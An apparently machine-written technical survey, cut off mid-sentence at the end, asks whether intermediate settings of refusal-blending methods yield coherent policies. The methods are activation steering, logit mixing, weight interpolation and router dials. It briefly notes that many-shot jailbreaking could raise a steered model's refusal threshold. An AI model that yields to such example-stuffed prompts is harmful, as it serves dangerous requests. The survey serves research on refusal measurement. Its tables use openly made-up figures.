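# Do intermediate settings of blended AI behaviors form coherent policies?

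## Four ways to blend behaviors, and what coherence would mean

Developers can adjust how readily a large language model refuses requests. One method is to blend two behaviors, such as a strict and a permissive version of the same model, in a proportion controlled by a single number. The two behaviors are the endpoints of the blend, and the number's value is its setting. At an intermediate setting, the model may follow a rule of its own, stricter than one endpoint and laxer than the other. It may also behave inconsistently, refusing a request that it answered a minute earlier, or refusing a harmless question and then helping with a dangerous one. Published tests mostly measure the share of requests the model refuses at each setting, which can be the same in both cases.

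### A language model as a policy

A policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, by which a model maps each request to a response. Language models are policies of the probabilistic kind. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, write the probability of a response $y$ to a request $x$ as a product over its tokens (words or fragments of words), each one conditional on those before it:

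$$\pi(y \mid x)=\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid y_1,x)\cdots\pi(y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1},x)$$

The probability that the model refuses a request $x$ is the sum of $\pi(y \mid x)$ over every response $y$ that counts as a refusal. The average of this probability over a test set is the expected refusal rate, which measures over-refusal when the requests are harmless. Whether a middle setting is coherent depends on the probabilities for individual requests, which can't be recovered from the average.

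Refusal is a convenient main example because the decision is close to binary, though some responses are partial refusals, which give some of what the user wanted and withhold the rest. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), for example, a user asks for a working exploit of a published software flaw, and the default model declines but offers a version scanner and detection rules. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave such responses their own label, between refusing and complying. A study with only two labels has to count each partial refusal as one or the other, and that choice affects its refusal rate.

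### The four dials

Activation steering changes the model's internal state while it runs. At a chosen layer that state is a long list of numbers, $h$, and the developer adds to it a steering vector $v$ scaled by a coefficient $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found a vector for refusal by averaging a model's activations over 128 harmful prompts and subtracting the average over 128 harmless ones. Adding this vector to the activations with a positive coefficient pushes the model toward refusing, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this works even on harmless requests. A negative coefficient pushes the model toward compliance, and a coefficient of zero leaves it unchanged. The formula sets no limit on the coefficient's size.

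Logit mixing runs two models side by side. At each step both models score every possible next token, and the developer takes a weighted average of the scores, or logits, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left[\lambda z_{\text{strict}} + (1-\lambda) z_{\text{permissive}}\right]$$

Liu and colleagues mixed a model with the reference model it had been aligned from. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the reference model and setting it to 1 gives the aligned model. They also tried values up to 10. Running two models doubles the memory and time needed for each response.

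Weight interpolation avoids that cost by building a single new model, each of whose parameters is a weighted average of the corresponding parameters in two others:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{+} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{-}$$

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, trained pairs of models toward opposite extremes of five style attributes, including politeness and formality. The average attribute score rose smoothly as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1, measured over 1,000 writing prompts with three continuations each. They did not study refusal or report results for individual prompts.

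The last dial acts on a router, the component that decides which sub-network ("expert") handles a token. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, gave three layers of a model three extra safety experts apiece, trained these on harmful requests, and kept the original sub-network as a general expert. Their dial $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 and changes the router's score $R_i$ for each expert:

$$S_i=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{R_i+\Delta_i}{s(\tau)}\right),\qquad \Delta_{\text{general}}=(0.5-\tau)\,C,\qquad \Delta_{\text{safety}}=\frac{(\tau-0.5)\,C}{3}$$

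Here $C$ is a constant. At $\tau=0.5$ both adjustments vanish, and the router's training determines the routing. The divisor $s(\tau)$ is about 0.5 there and shrinks almost to zero at both ends of the range, so routing is a mixture in the middle and nearly all-or-nothing at the extremes. Sun and colleagues call $\tau$ a "safety temperature", which differs from the sampling temperature that controls how randomly a model picks tokens.

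### Why a developer would want a middle setting

Strict and permissive versions of a model can differ greatly in how many requests they complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests in an internal test of advanced cybersecurity work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on it and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI concedes that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and it gives the permissive model only to people and organizations it has approved. The two models are separate products rather than ends of a dial, but a dial would let a developer choose intermediate settings across a gap like this.

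Some evidence also suggests that intermediate settings can be better than either extreme. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often steered models refuse harmful prompts and benign ones. The gap was largest at intermediate steering strengths and closed as the strength grew, because the strongest steering made the models refuse nearly everything. Sun and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between safety and over-refusal with their router dial, and they leave the choice of setting to whoever deploys the model. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the setting by user or task, without retraining.

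All of this evidence comes from averages. A setting that refuses most harmful requests and few harmless ones is attractive, but a user who depends on it also needs to know that if it answers a request today, it will answer the same request tomorrow.

### Five properties of a coherent setting

Coherence covers five separate properties, and a dial can have some of them while lacking others.

If a user sends the same request twice at one setting, the model should make the same decision both times. A change in the decision is called a flip. Models choose tokens at random, so perfect agreement is too much to ask, and which requests flip matters more. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), probably the closest published parallel to a coherence test, includes this kind of check. It tests safety judges, which are models that read a record of an AI agent's actions along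 with a written safety policy and return a verdict of safe or unsafe. Weng, Feng and Xie reran identical prompts to measure background flips. When they then reworded the policies, they treated flips as tolerable on cases where the human labels conflicted, and as failures of the judge on clear cases.

As the dial moves from lax to strict, the model's decision on each request should change at most once. That change marks the request threshold, the setting at which refusal becomes more likely than an answer. Some dials change a decision more than once. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), refusal of unsafe requests rose with the steering coefficient, peaked, and then fell to near zero. At high strength, the model no longer refused most of the requests it had refused at the peak, so its decision must have changed twice on any of those it had answered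 at first. An average refusal rate that rises and then falls can therefore reveal such reversals, but a steadily rising one can't rule them out.

Settings are nested when the model refuses, at every stricter setting, whatever it refuses at a laxer one. Nesting guarantees that the model switches between answering and refusing a given request at most once as the dial gets stricter. A single switch doesn't guarantee nesting, because the model could go from refusing to answering. The content filter in Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini models is nested by construction. It rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and a slider sets the rating at which blocking starts, so "block most" stops everything that "block few" would stop. But that filter is separate from the model and rates text that already exists. The four dials change how the model produces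 text, so each setting could in principle divide requests into refusals and answers in its own way.

OpenAI's three access levels for GPT-5.5 illustrate nesting. The default level withheld the exploit. The level for vetted defenders wrote it but would not run it on a live target, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive, also built the live-target attack. However, these examples come from only two prompts, which OpenAI chose to illustrate its product, so they cannot establish nesting. OpenAI also does not show how the default level handles the second prompt. Weng and colleagues provide better evidence, though for judges. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and almost all of the changes were from unsafe to safe. With only two policies, a verdict cannot change more than once, so their result is evidence about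 the direction of change but not about how a judge would behave along a longer scale.

Paraphrases should get the same decision. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote five rewordings of each of 2,000 prompts from over-refusal tests, and found models that accepted one phrasing of a prompt and refused another. Consistency was separate from refusal rate, since stricter refusal did not always bring more inconsistency. However, their automatic check let through rewordings with only moderate similarity to the original (a cosine of 0.60 between sentence embeddings), and some of these may differ enough to deserve a different decision. Weng and colleagues had three people certify that each rewording of a policy kept its meaning, and still saw up to 9.1% of verdicts flip beyond the background rate.

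Finally, the response should be intelligible and not contradict itself. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a refusal into a statement of non-compliance and a rationale, and a blended model might produce both and then supply the forbidden content anyway. Liu and colleagues give an example that comes close. Asked how to make a fake credit card, their model gave steps at $\lambda=0$ and a warning at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=1/6$ it said it did "not condone or endorse any criminal activities" and then gave a general overview. The response is a partial refusal if that overview is vague, but contradicts itself if the overview amounts to instructions. At $\lambda=10$ the reply was still a warning, but its words had begun to run together.

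### Five requests at three settings

The table gives made-up refusal probabilities for five requests under three patterns of behavior. Each cell lists the probabilities at the lax, middle and strict settings, in that order, where 0 means the model always answers and 1 means it always refuses.

| Request | Nested policy | Lottery | Erratic pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what a firewall does | 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 0, 1 |
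| Explain how a published software flaw works | 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Write a scanner for unpatched machines | 0, 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Write a working exploit to test a patch | 0, 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Run the exploit on a stranger's server | 1, 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Average refusal rate | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 |

A chart of refusal rate against setting would show the same straight line for all three. Under the erratic pattern, the model responds to a given request the same way every time at a given setting, but at the strict setting it declines to explain a firewall and attacks a stranger's server. As the setting changes, its response to the request about the published flaw changes twice, and its response to the request to run the exploit changes once, in the wrong direction. Under the lottery, the probability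 of refusal rises steadily with the setting but doesn't depend on what the user asked for. Two runs of the same request at the middle setting disagree with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. A tester who ran each request once per setting could easily mistake the lottery for the erratic pattern.

A policy can involve chance and still be coherent, so chance alone is not the problem with the lottery. Suppose the five refusal probabilities at the middle setting were 0.01, 0.02, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.97. The average is again 0.4, but two runs now disagree on about one request in ten, mostly on the scanner and the exploit, where a person might also hesitate. This policy is coherent if turning the dial moves every probability in the same direction and keeps the requests in the same order, as it would in a simple model where the dial shifts each request's odds. Agreement between runs is then a matter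 of degree, and nesting means that no request's probability of refusal falls as the dial gets stricter.

A sudden jump in the average isn't necessarily a sign of trouble either. Suppose the last three requests in the table all have thresholds between 0.50 and 0.51. The refusal rate then rises from zero to 60% between those two settings, even though each of the three requests changes exactly once and the settings are nested. The developer has no practical way to choose a rate in between, but the policy is orderly on both sides of the jump.

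Coherence also does not guarantee good judgment. A model that always refused the firewall question first and the attack on the server last would have nested settings, but its policy would be terrible.

### Fluency is a different measurement

Papers on steering often report a "coherence" score, but it measures how well a response is written, not whether the model follows a coherent policy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence as linguistic quality, meaning fluency, structure and grammaticality, and has a second language model rate it from 0 to 100. Under the rating instructions in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a completely incorrect answer could still score 100. Fluency is a better name for this. A rater sees one response at a time, so a model that refuses a request on one run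 and answers it on the next would get full marks both times if both responses were well written.

Fluency scores are still useful because strong steering damages text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that they fell steadily as the coefficient grew, while the intended trait was strongest at moderate values. Other measures can miss the damage. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, moved by no more than half a percentage point for nearly all the traits tested, even at strengths where the text was garbled. Garbled text also distorts the count of refusals, because a classifier that looks for refusal phrases will find none and may record an answer. A high fluency score makes that error less likely, but the decisions themselves still need to be checked request by request.

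## Theory of a dial that shifts the odds of each request

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue for a simple model in which steering adds the same amount to the log-odds of a behavior whatever the input. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the behavior occurs to the probability that it doesn't, so zero means even odds. If the model holds for refusal, a request-by-request check should find that the settings are nested and that the requests keep their order, from least to most likely to be refused, as the dial turns. The evidence for the model consists of averages, measured at moderate steering strengths for behaviors other than refusal.

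### From a direction to a sigmoid

The derivation starts from the linear representation hypothesis. This holds that a model's internal state $h$ is a sum of directions $d_i$, one per concept, each multiplied by the degree $\beta_i$ to which the concept is present. The directions are nearly perpendicular to one another:

$$h=\sum_i \beta_i d_i,\qquad d_i\cdot d_j\approx 0 \ \text{ for } i\neq j$$

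Bigelow and colleagues also assume that a logistic classifier can read a concept $c$ off the state, with weights that point along $d_c$. The log-odds of the concept are then $d_c\cdot h$ plus a constant. The other directions drop out because they are perpendicular to $d_c$. Steering with coefficient $m$ replaces $h$ with $h+m\,d_c$, which gives

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid h+m\,d_c)}{1-p(c\mid h+m\,d_c)}=\log\frac{p(c\mid h)}{1-p(c\mid h)}+a\,m,\qquad a=\lVert d_c\rVert^2$$

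The added term $a\,m$ does not depend on the input. In the paper's Bayesian terms, steering changes the model's prior belief in a concept, while examples in the prompt supply evidence for or against it.

The last assumption is that behavior follows belief, so that the probability of acting on a concept equals the probability the model assigns to it. Applied to refusal, with $b_x$ as the log-odds of refusing request $x$ when $m=0$, the model becomes

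$$P(\text{refuse}\mid x,m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_x+a\,m)}}$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steepest at even odds and flattens toward 0 and 1. The odds are even, and the log-odds are zero, at the request's threshold, $m=-b_x/a$. Averaging two models' next-token probabilities would instead change each probability linearly.

Examples in the prompt enter the same equation. If the prompt contains $N$ examples of the behavior, the log-odds are

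$$a\,m+b+\gamma N^{k}$$

where $\gamma$ and $k$ are fitted constants and $k$ is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. Setting the sum to zero gives the number of examples at which the behavior becomes more likely than not:

$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/k}$$

This is a boundary between two phases. A slight change to the prompt or the coefficient makes little difference far from the boundary, but near it the same change can reverse the usual response. The equation is relevant to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. If the equation applies to refusal, such a prompt raises the request threshold, and a setting strict enough for a request on its own may be too lax for the same request after a hundred examples.

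### The same average from different policies

Suppose three requests have base log-odds of −4, −2 and 0 and share a slope of $a=4$. The table gives their refusal probabilities at three settings. Its last row describes a different policy, under which three requests each have base log-odds of −1.31 and a slope of 2.62.

| Request | Setting 0 | Setting 0.5 | Setting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base log-odds −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
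| Base log-odds −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Base log-odds 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Average of the three | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Each of three identical requests | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

At setting 0.5, both policies refuse half the time on average. Two runs of a request with refusal probability $p$ disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 21%, 50% and 21% for the three different requests, or 31% on average, and 50% for each of the three identical requests. Whether the first policy refuses therefore depends mostly on the request, while the second refuses every request at random with even odds.

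Measuring the average at more settings would hardly help, because the two average curves never differ by as much as one percentage point between settings 0 and 1, and an ordinary test set could not reveal so small a difference. In the example, the average also has a shallower slope than the individual requests, 2.62 against 4. Bigelow and colleagues describe the constant shift as applying both to a single input and to a population of inputs. Strictly, if it holds for each input, it can't also hold for the average probability unless all the inputs start from the same log-odds.

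With equal positive slopes, the settings are nested, since every refusal probability rises with the dial. The requests also stay in the same order of refusal probability, because adding the same number to two log-odds doesn't change which is larger. Single runs can still appear to contradict the nesting. The middle request has a refusal probability of 0.50 at setting 0.5 and 0.73 at setting 0.75, so a tester who runs it once at each setting has a 13% chance of seeing a refusal at the laxer setting and an answer at the stricter one.

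### When slopes differ

Suppose one request has log-odds of refusal of $-3+4m$ and another has $-1+m$. At $m=0$, the model refuses the first 5% of the time and the second 27%. Both probabilities are 42% at $m=2/3$. At $m=1$, the model refuses the first 73% of the time and the second 50%. The first request reaches 50% at $m=0.75$ and the second at $m=1$. Between these thresholds, the model usually refuses the first request but not the second, even though it was less likely to refuse the first at $m=0$.

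Both probabilities still rise throughout, so the settings remain nested. But the unequal slopes change which request the model is more likely to refuse. A developer who finds that the model refuses dangerous requests more often than harmless ones at a lax setting can't assume the same is true at a stricter setting.

Nesting breaks when some slopes are negative. For example, two requests might have refusal log-odds of $-1+2m$ and $1-2m$. As $m$ goes from 0 to 1, the first request's refusal probability rises from 27% to 73% and the second's falls from 73% to 27%. Their average is 50% at every setting, so the dial would appear to do nothing on a chart of the refusal rate. Negative slopes are a practical concern, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the share of inputs that steering moves the wrong way.

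### Tests on persona questions

Bigelow and colleagues tested their equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one for each persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The answer that fits the persona is yes for half the statements and no for the rest, so a bias toward one word would not increase the overall match with the persona. Each prompt included 0 to 128 earlier questions with answers that fit the persona.

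The researchers read the probability of the matching answer directly from the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". They averaged it over 100 sampled prompts for each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths, giving 725 averages per persona. They left out a few neighboring strengths at a time, fitted the four constants $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $k$ to the rest, and predicted the averages at the strengths left out. The correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. For the predicted crossover points $N^*$, the correlation was 0.97.

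The theory also fits other models. The correlation for the averages was 0.98 on Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Crossover predictions were somewhat worse on Qwen, at 0.91. The correlation was 0.87 for traits that the models already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

These results are good evidence that steering and examples combine roughly as the equation predicts, but weaker evidence that the shift is the same for every request. The measured averages run from near 0 to near 1, so almost any S-shaped curve would correlate well with them. Most of the strengths left out of the fit also lay between strengths included in it. More importantly, Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages, and they acknowledge that their model describes these better than the raw data. They had a probability for each prompt but did not report individual slopes,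 so their results can't show whether the slopes were equal. They did not test refusal.

The method has limits. Steering worked in only one layer or a few, and the researchers chose the layer with the strongest effect. They built their vectors only from differences between average activations. In some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The theory covers only concepts that are either present or absent, so it isn't obvious how it would apply to a partial refusal. In a further test with three possible labels, the correlation was 0.96, but the test tracked only the probability of the target label.

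### A test that averages can support

We can still test one consequence of the model with averages. If a change of context adds the same amount $\delta$ to every request's log-odds, and all requests have the same slope $a$, then each request's curve shifts sideways by $\delta/a$ without changing shape, and so does the average curve.

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) compared steering curves in ordinary chat and in an agent loop, where the model also reads tool instructions and tool results. The steering either induced or suppressed refusal, with about 200 prompts per comparison. The midpoint of the curve, where steering has half its full effect, often moved. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose from a coefficient of 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent loop, and on Gemma-3-12B, which has a different coefficient scale, it fell from 2,320 to 1,434. If a developer calibrated the dial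 in chat, the same setting would therefore produce a different policy in an agent.

In all five cases that Pinto compared, a sideways shift of the curve explained the change better than a vertical stretch. But in three cases, the curve moved by different distances at the 25% and 75% response levels, which a pure shift would not produce. Either the slopes differed between requests or the agent context affected some requests more than others, and the averages can't show which. Pinto always took each model's most likely next token, so these curves don't show how much repeated runs would disagree.

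### Why the probability of a word can rise and then fall

A behavior such as refusal can begin with many words, and steering does not affect them equally. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved how each word's probability changes with the steering coefficient $\alpha$ in a simplified language model. They assume that the vocabulary divides into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, and that each prompt uses tokens from only one group. A token's probability depends only on whether the prompt comes from its group, and is higher if it does. They also assume that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly and that its output scores are a linear function of its internal state. The steering vector is again a difference between average internal states. Taimeskhanov and colleagues concede that real prompts mix concepts and that abstract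 concepts rarely match a fixed set of tokens.

Under these assumptions, steering multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by an exponential factor and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$p_\alpha(z\mid x)=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid x)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

$M(z)$ measures how strongly a token is associated with the target concept. It is the token's average log probability over prompts that express the concept, minus the same average over prompts that don't. A token's probability rises as long as its $M(z)$ is above the average $M$ of all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. This average climbs as $\alpha$ grows, because steering moves probability toward tokens with high $M$. For most tokens, the average eventually passes their $M(z)$, so their probability rises, peaks and then declines. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest $M$,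 which rise at every setting, and those with the lowest, which always fall. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it.

For example, suppose the model can begin its response to a request in only three ways, with "Sorry" ($M=2$), "I" ($M=1$) or "Sure" ($M=-1$), and that the first two always lead to a refusal.

| First word | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=4$ |
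|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| "I" | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Refusal in total | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The probability of "I" rises and falls while the total probability of refusal only rises. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in general, the total probability of the target concept increases with $\alpha$ along a roughly sigmoidal curve. A single word's probability can therefore change direction even as refusal keeps becoming more likely.

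Cheng and colleagues estimate the probability that a model refuses a request by adding up the next-token probabilities of words that typically open a refusal, such as "I". This avoids repeated sampling. But if their list leaves out a word that strong steering favors, the measured probability could fall while the true one keeps rising. The measure can also count some answers as refusals, because an answer can begin with "I" too.

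The same mathematics explains why slopes might differ between requests. At any setting, the slope of the refusal log-odds is the average $M$ of the refusal words minus the average $M$ of all other words, with each word weighted by its probability for that request. A second request might have the same 10% chance of refusal at $\alpha=0$, but with the probabilities of "Sorry" and "I" swapped. At $\alpha=1$ the model would refuse it 68% of the time, compared with 49% for the first. The same steering vector would add 2.9 to the refusal log-odds of the second request and 2.2 to those of the first. The constant shift of Bigelow and colleagues is the special case in which all refusal words share one value of $M$ and all other words share another.

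Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, and on twelve concepts that included evil, joy and lying but not refusal. For individual prompts, token probabilities rose and fell as predicted across models and concepts. To measure the concepts themselves, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and asked another model whether the concept was present. The averages mostly followed sigmoid curves, though steering in early layers gave more erratic ones. Thirty-two completions would be enough to roughly measure how much runs of the same prompt disagree, but the published curves average over the prompts.

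One exception came largely from the measurement. When the researchers steered a small Gemma model toward evil, the concept became more common, then less, then more again. The judging model had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A more precise instruction to the judge removed most of the early rise. A careless refusal classifier could likewise make a steering dial appear to reverse decisions.

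### Where the constant shift breaks down

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured log-odds over a wider range of strengths. They compared the probabilities of two prepared answers to the same question, one expressing a trait and the other its opposite, on two models and three datasets. The log-odds grew in a nearly straight line at small coefficients, then bent, and finally leveled off. Xu and colleagues explain this with a factor $D(m)$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks as steering pushes the internal state away from the states the model learned to handle in training. In their formula the log-odds are

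$$(a\,m+\beta_x)\,D(m)+b$$

where $\beta_x$ depends on the request. The formula fitted the measurements closely, explaining more than 95% of the variation in most cases. Xu and colleagues report these fits by dataset, not by request, and note that safety-critical content remains largely unexplored.

If this formula describes refusal, the log-odds of refusing two requests $x$ and $y$ differ by $(\beta_x-\beta_y)\,D(m)$. Their order stays the same, but the gap closes as $D(m)$ shrinks, so refusal depends less on which request is made. A request's log-odds can also start to fall once $D(m)$ falls faster than $a\,m$ grows, which ends nesting. In practice $D(m)$ is an average over inputs, so the log-odds of some requests may start to fall sooner than others.

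The formula also covers changes to a model's weights, such as weight interpolation. A steering vector adds the same change to the internal state for every request, but a change to the weights multiplies the state that the request has already produced, so the size of its effect depends on the request. So there is less reason to expect equal slopes from a dial that acts on weights, even at small settings.

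Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a result about very strong steering that holds for real transformer architectures, without the assumptions of their simplified model. Transformers rescale their internal state before computing output scores, so a very large steering vector outweighs everything else in that state. In the limit, the scores depend only on the vector and not on the prompt. Every request then has the same probability of refusal, as in the lottery in the earlier table of five requests. Bigelow and colleagues similarly found that, with very strong steering, the probability of the matching answer on their persona questions drifted back to 50%, even after long prompts full of examples.

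The common limit depends on which words the vector itself favors. If it favors refusals, the refusal rate should level off near 100%, which fits the curves in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that rise and saturate. If it favors text fragments with no clear meaning, refusals should disappear again. That would fit the collapse of refusal in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which began beyond coefficients of about 0.3 to 0.5. In either case, if a request's refusal probability rises above the common limit, it must fall again as the coefficient grows, so nesting can hold for that request only below some maximum coefficient.

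## Mixing the output probabilities of two models

A developer with a strict and a permissive model can blend them by tossing a weighted coin for each request, by averaging the two models' probabilities at every token, or by averaging their logits. These methods can yield the same refusal rate but differ in how often two runs of the same request disagree. One reason to average logits is that it approximates the model that training would have produced with a different penalty for departing from its starting point. Experiments support the approximation for average performance, but they did not measure refusal and provide little evidence about individual requests.

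### Coin tosses and averaged logits

With weight $\lambda$ on the strict model, the coin toss gives a response $y$ to a request $x$ the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_{\text{strict}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{permissive}}(y\mid x)$$

This is an arithmetic mixture of whole responses, so its refusal probability is the same weighted average of the two models' refusal probabilities. An equal mixture refuses half the time on every request that the strict model always refuses and the permissive model always answers. Averaging the probabilities at each token gives the same refusal rate if the first token determines whether the model refuses, though the rest of the response can differ.

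Averaging logits gives a geometric mixture, because the softmax function exponentiates the logits and so turns their sum into a product. The probability of the next token $v$ is

$$p(v)\propto p_{\text{strict}}(v)^{\lambda}\,p_{\text{permissive}}(v)^{1-\lambda}$$

where $\propto$ means that a rescaling makes the results add up to 1. If the first token is a choice between refusing and answering, the log-odds of refusal move in a straight line from the permissive model's value to the strict model's. The slope is the difference between the two, so it varies by request, unlike the shared slope that Bigelow and colleagues proposed for steering. In this simple case the settings are nested as long as the strict model is at least as likely as the permissive one to refuse each request. The same holds for the coin toss.

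The table gives made-up refusal probabilities for two requests, with equal weight on each model.

| Request | Strict | Permissive | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a working exploit | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.595 | 0.83 |
| Write a scanner for unpatched machines | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.17 |
| Average refusal rate | 0.895 | 0.105 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both blends refuse half the time on average. But two runs of either request disagree 48% of the time with averaged probabilities and 28% of the time with averaged logits, because a nearly certain model has more influence on the averaged logits. Averaging logits doesn't always reduce disagreement. If one model refuses a request 90% of the time and the other 10%, both blends refuse it half the time.

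Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, explain the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both kinds of mixture minimize a weighted sum of divergences from the two models, but the divergences run in opposite directions. The sum for the arithmetic mixture penalizes leaving out anything that either model does, while the sum for the geometric mixture penalizes including anything that either model avoids. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, call these goals coverage and consensus, respectively.

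Geometric mixing can make a behavior common even when it is uncommon at both endpoints. Suppose the strict model refuses a request about 90% of the time, gives a partial answer 10% of the time and gives a full answer 0.01% of the time, and the permissive model has the reverse pattern. Arithmetic mixing gives partial answers 10% of the time at every setting. An equal geometric mixture gives them 84% of the time, because they are the only response that is reasonably likely under both models. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), however, mixing logits cannot recover an intermediate behavior that has very low probability under both endpoints. If each model gave partial answers 0.1% of the time, the equal geometric mixture would give them about 5% of the time.

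### A middle setting as a different training penalty

Alignment training usually maximizes a reward $r$ while penalizing the model for departing from the reference model it started as:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Among all possible distributions over responses, the best one is

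$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a developer has trained this model and wants to know what a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ would have produced. In the solution, $r/\beta$ becomes $\lambda r/\beta$. The developer doesn't need to know the reward, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is proportional to the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. Substituting that ratio gives

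$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_\beta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda}=\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;\pi_\beta^{\,\lambda}$$

This is a geometric mixture of the two models. A setting of 0.5 corresponds to doubling the penalty, and a setting of 2 to halving it. Liu and colleagues therefore call their logit mixing decoding-time realignment, or DeRa. In theory, a middle setting is the best policy for a particular tradeoff between earning reward and staying close to the reference model, but training only approximates the best policy, and the reward may be a poor guide to good behavior.

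The derivation assumes that one endpoint is the other's reference model. Liu and colleagues extend it to several models with different rewards. If a developer trained a strict and a permissive model from the same reference with the same $\beta$, and the mixing weights add up to 1, the reference cancels out. The mixture is then the best policy for the blended reward $\lambda r_{\text{strict}}+(1-\lambda)r_{\text{permissive}}$. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result that any fine-tuned model is optimal for some implied reward. That makes the formula very general, but the implied reward may not match anything the developer wanted.

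Even the exact mixture can break nesting. Suppose the reference model responds to a request with full instructions 90% of the time, a flat refusal 9% of the time and a safe partial answer 1% of the time, and that the rewards of these responses, divided by $\beta$, are 0, 6 and 10. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the probability of a flat refusal rises from 9% to 43% and then falls to 14%, because partial answers, which earn the most reward, eventually replace most of the refusals. The probability of full instructions falls from 90% to 21% and then to under 1%. A tester who counted partial answers as compliance would see compliance fall and then rise, even though the policy became safer throughout.

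### Why the mixture of whole responses does not split into tokens

The derivation applies to whole responses, but DeRa mixes one token at a time, and the results differ. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, trace the difference to the rescaling. At each step, token-level mixing divides by

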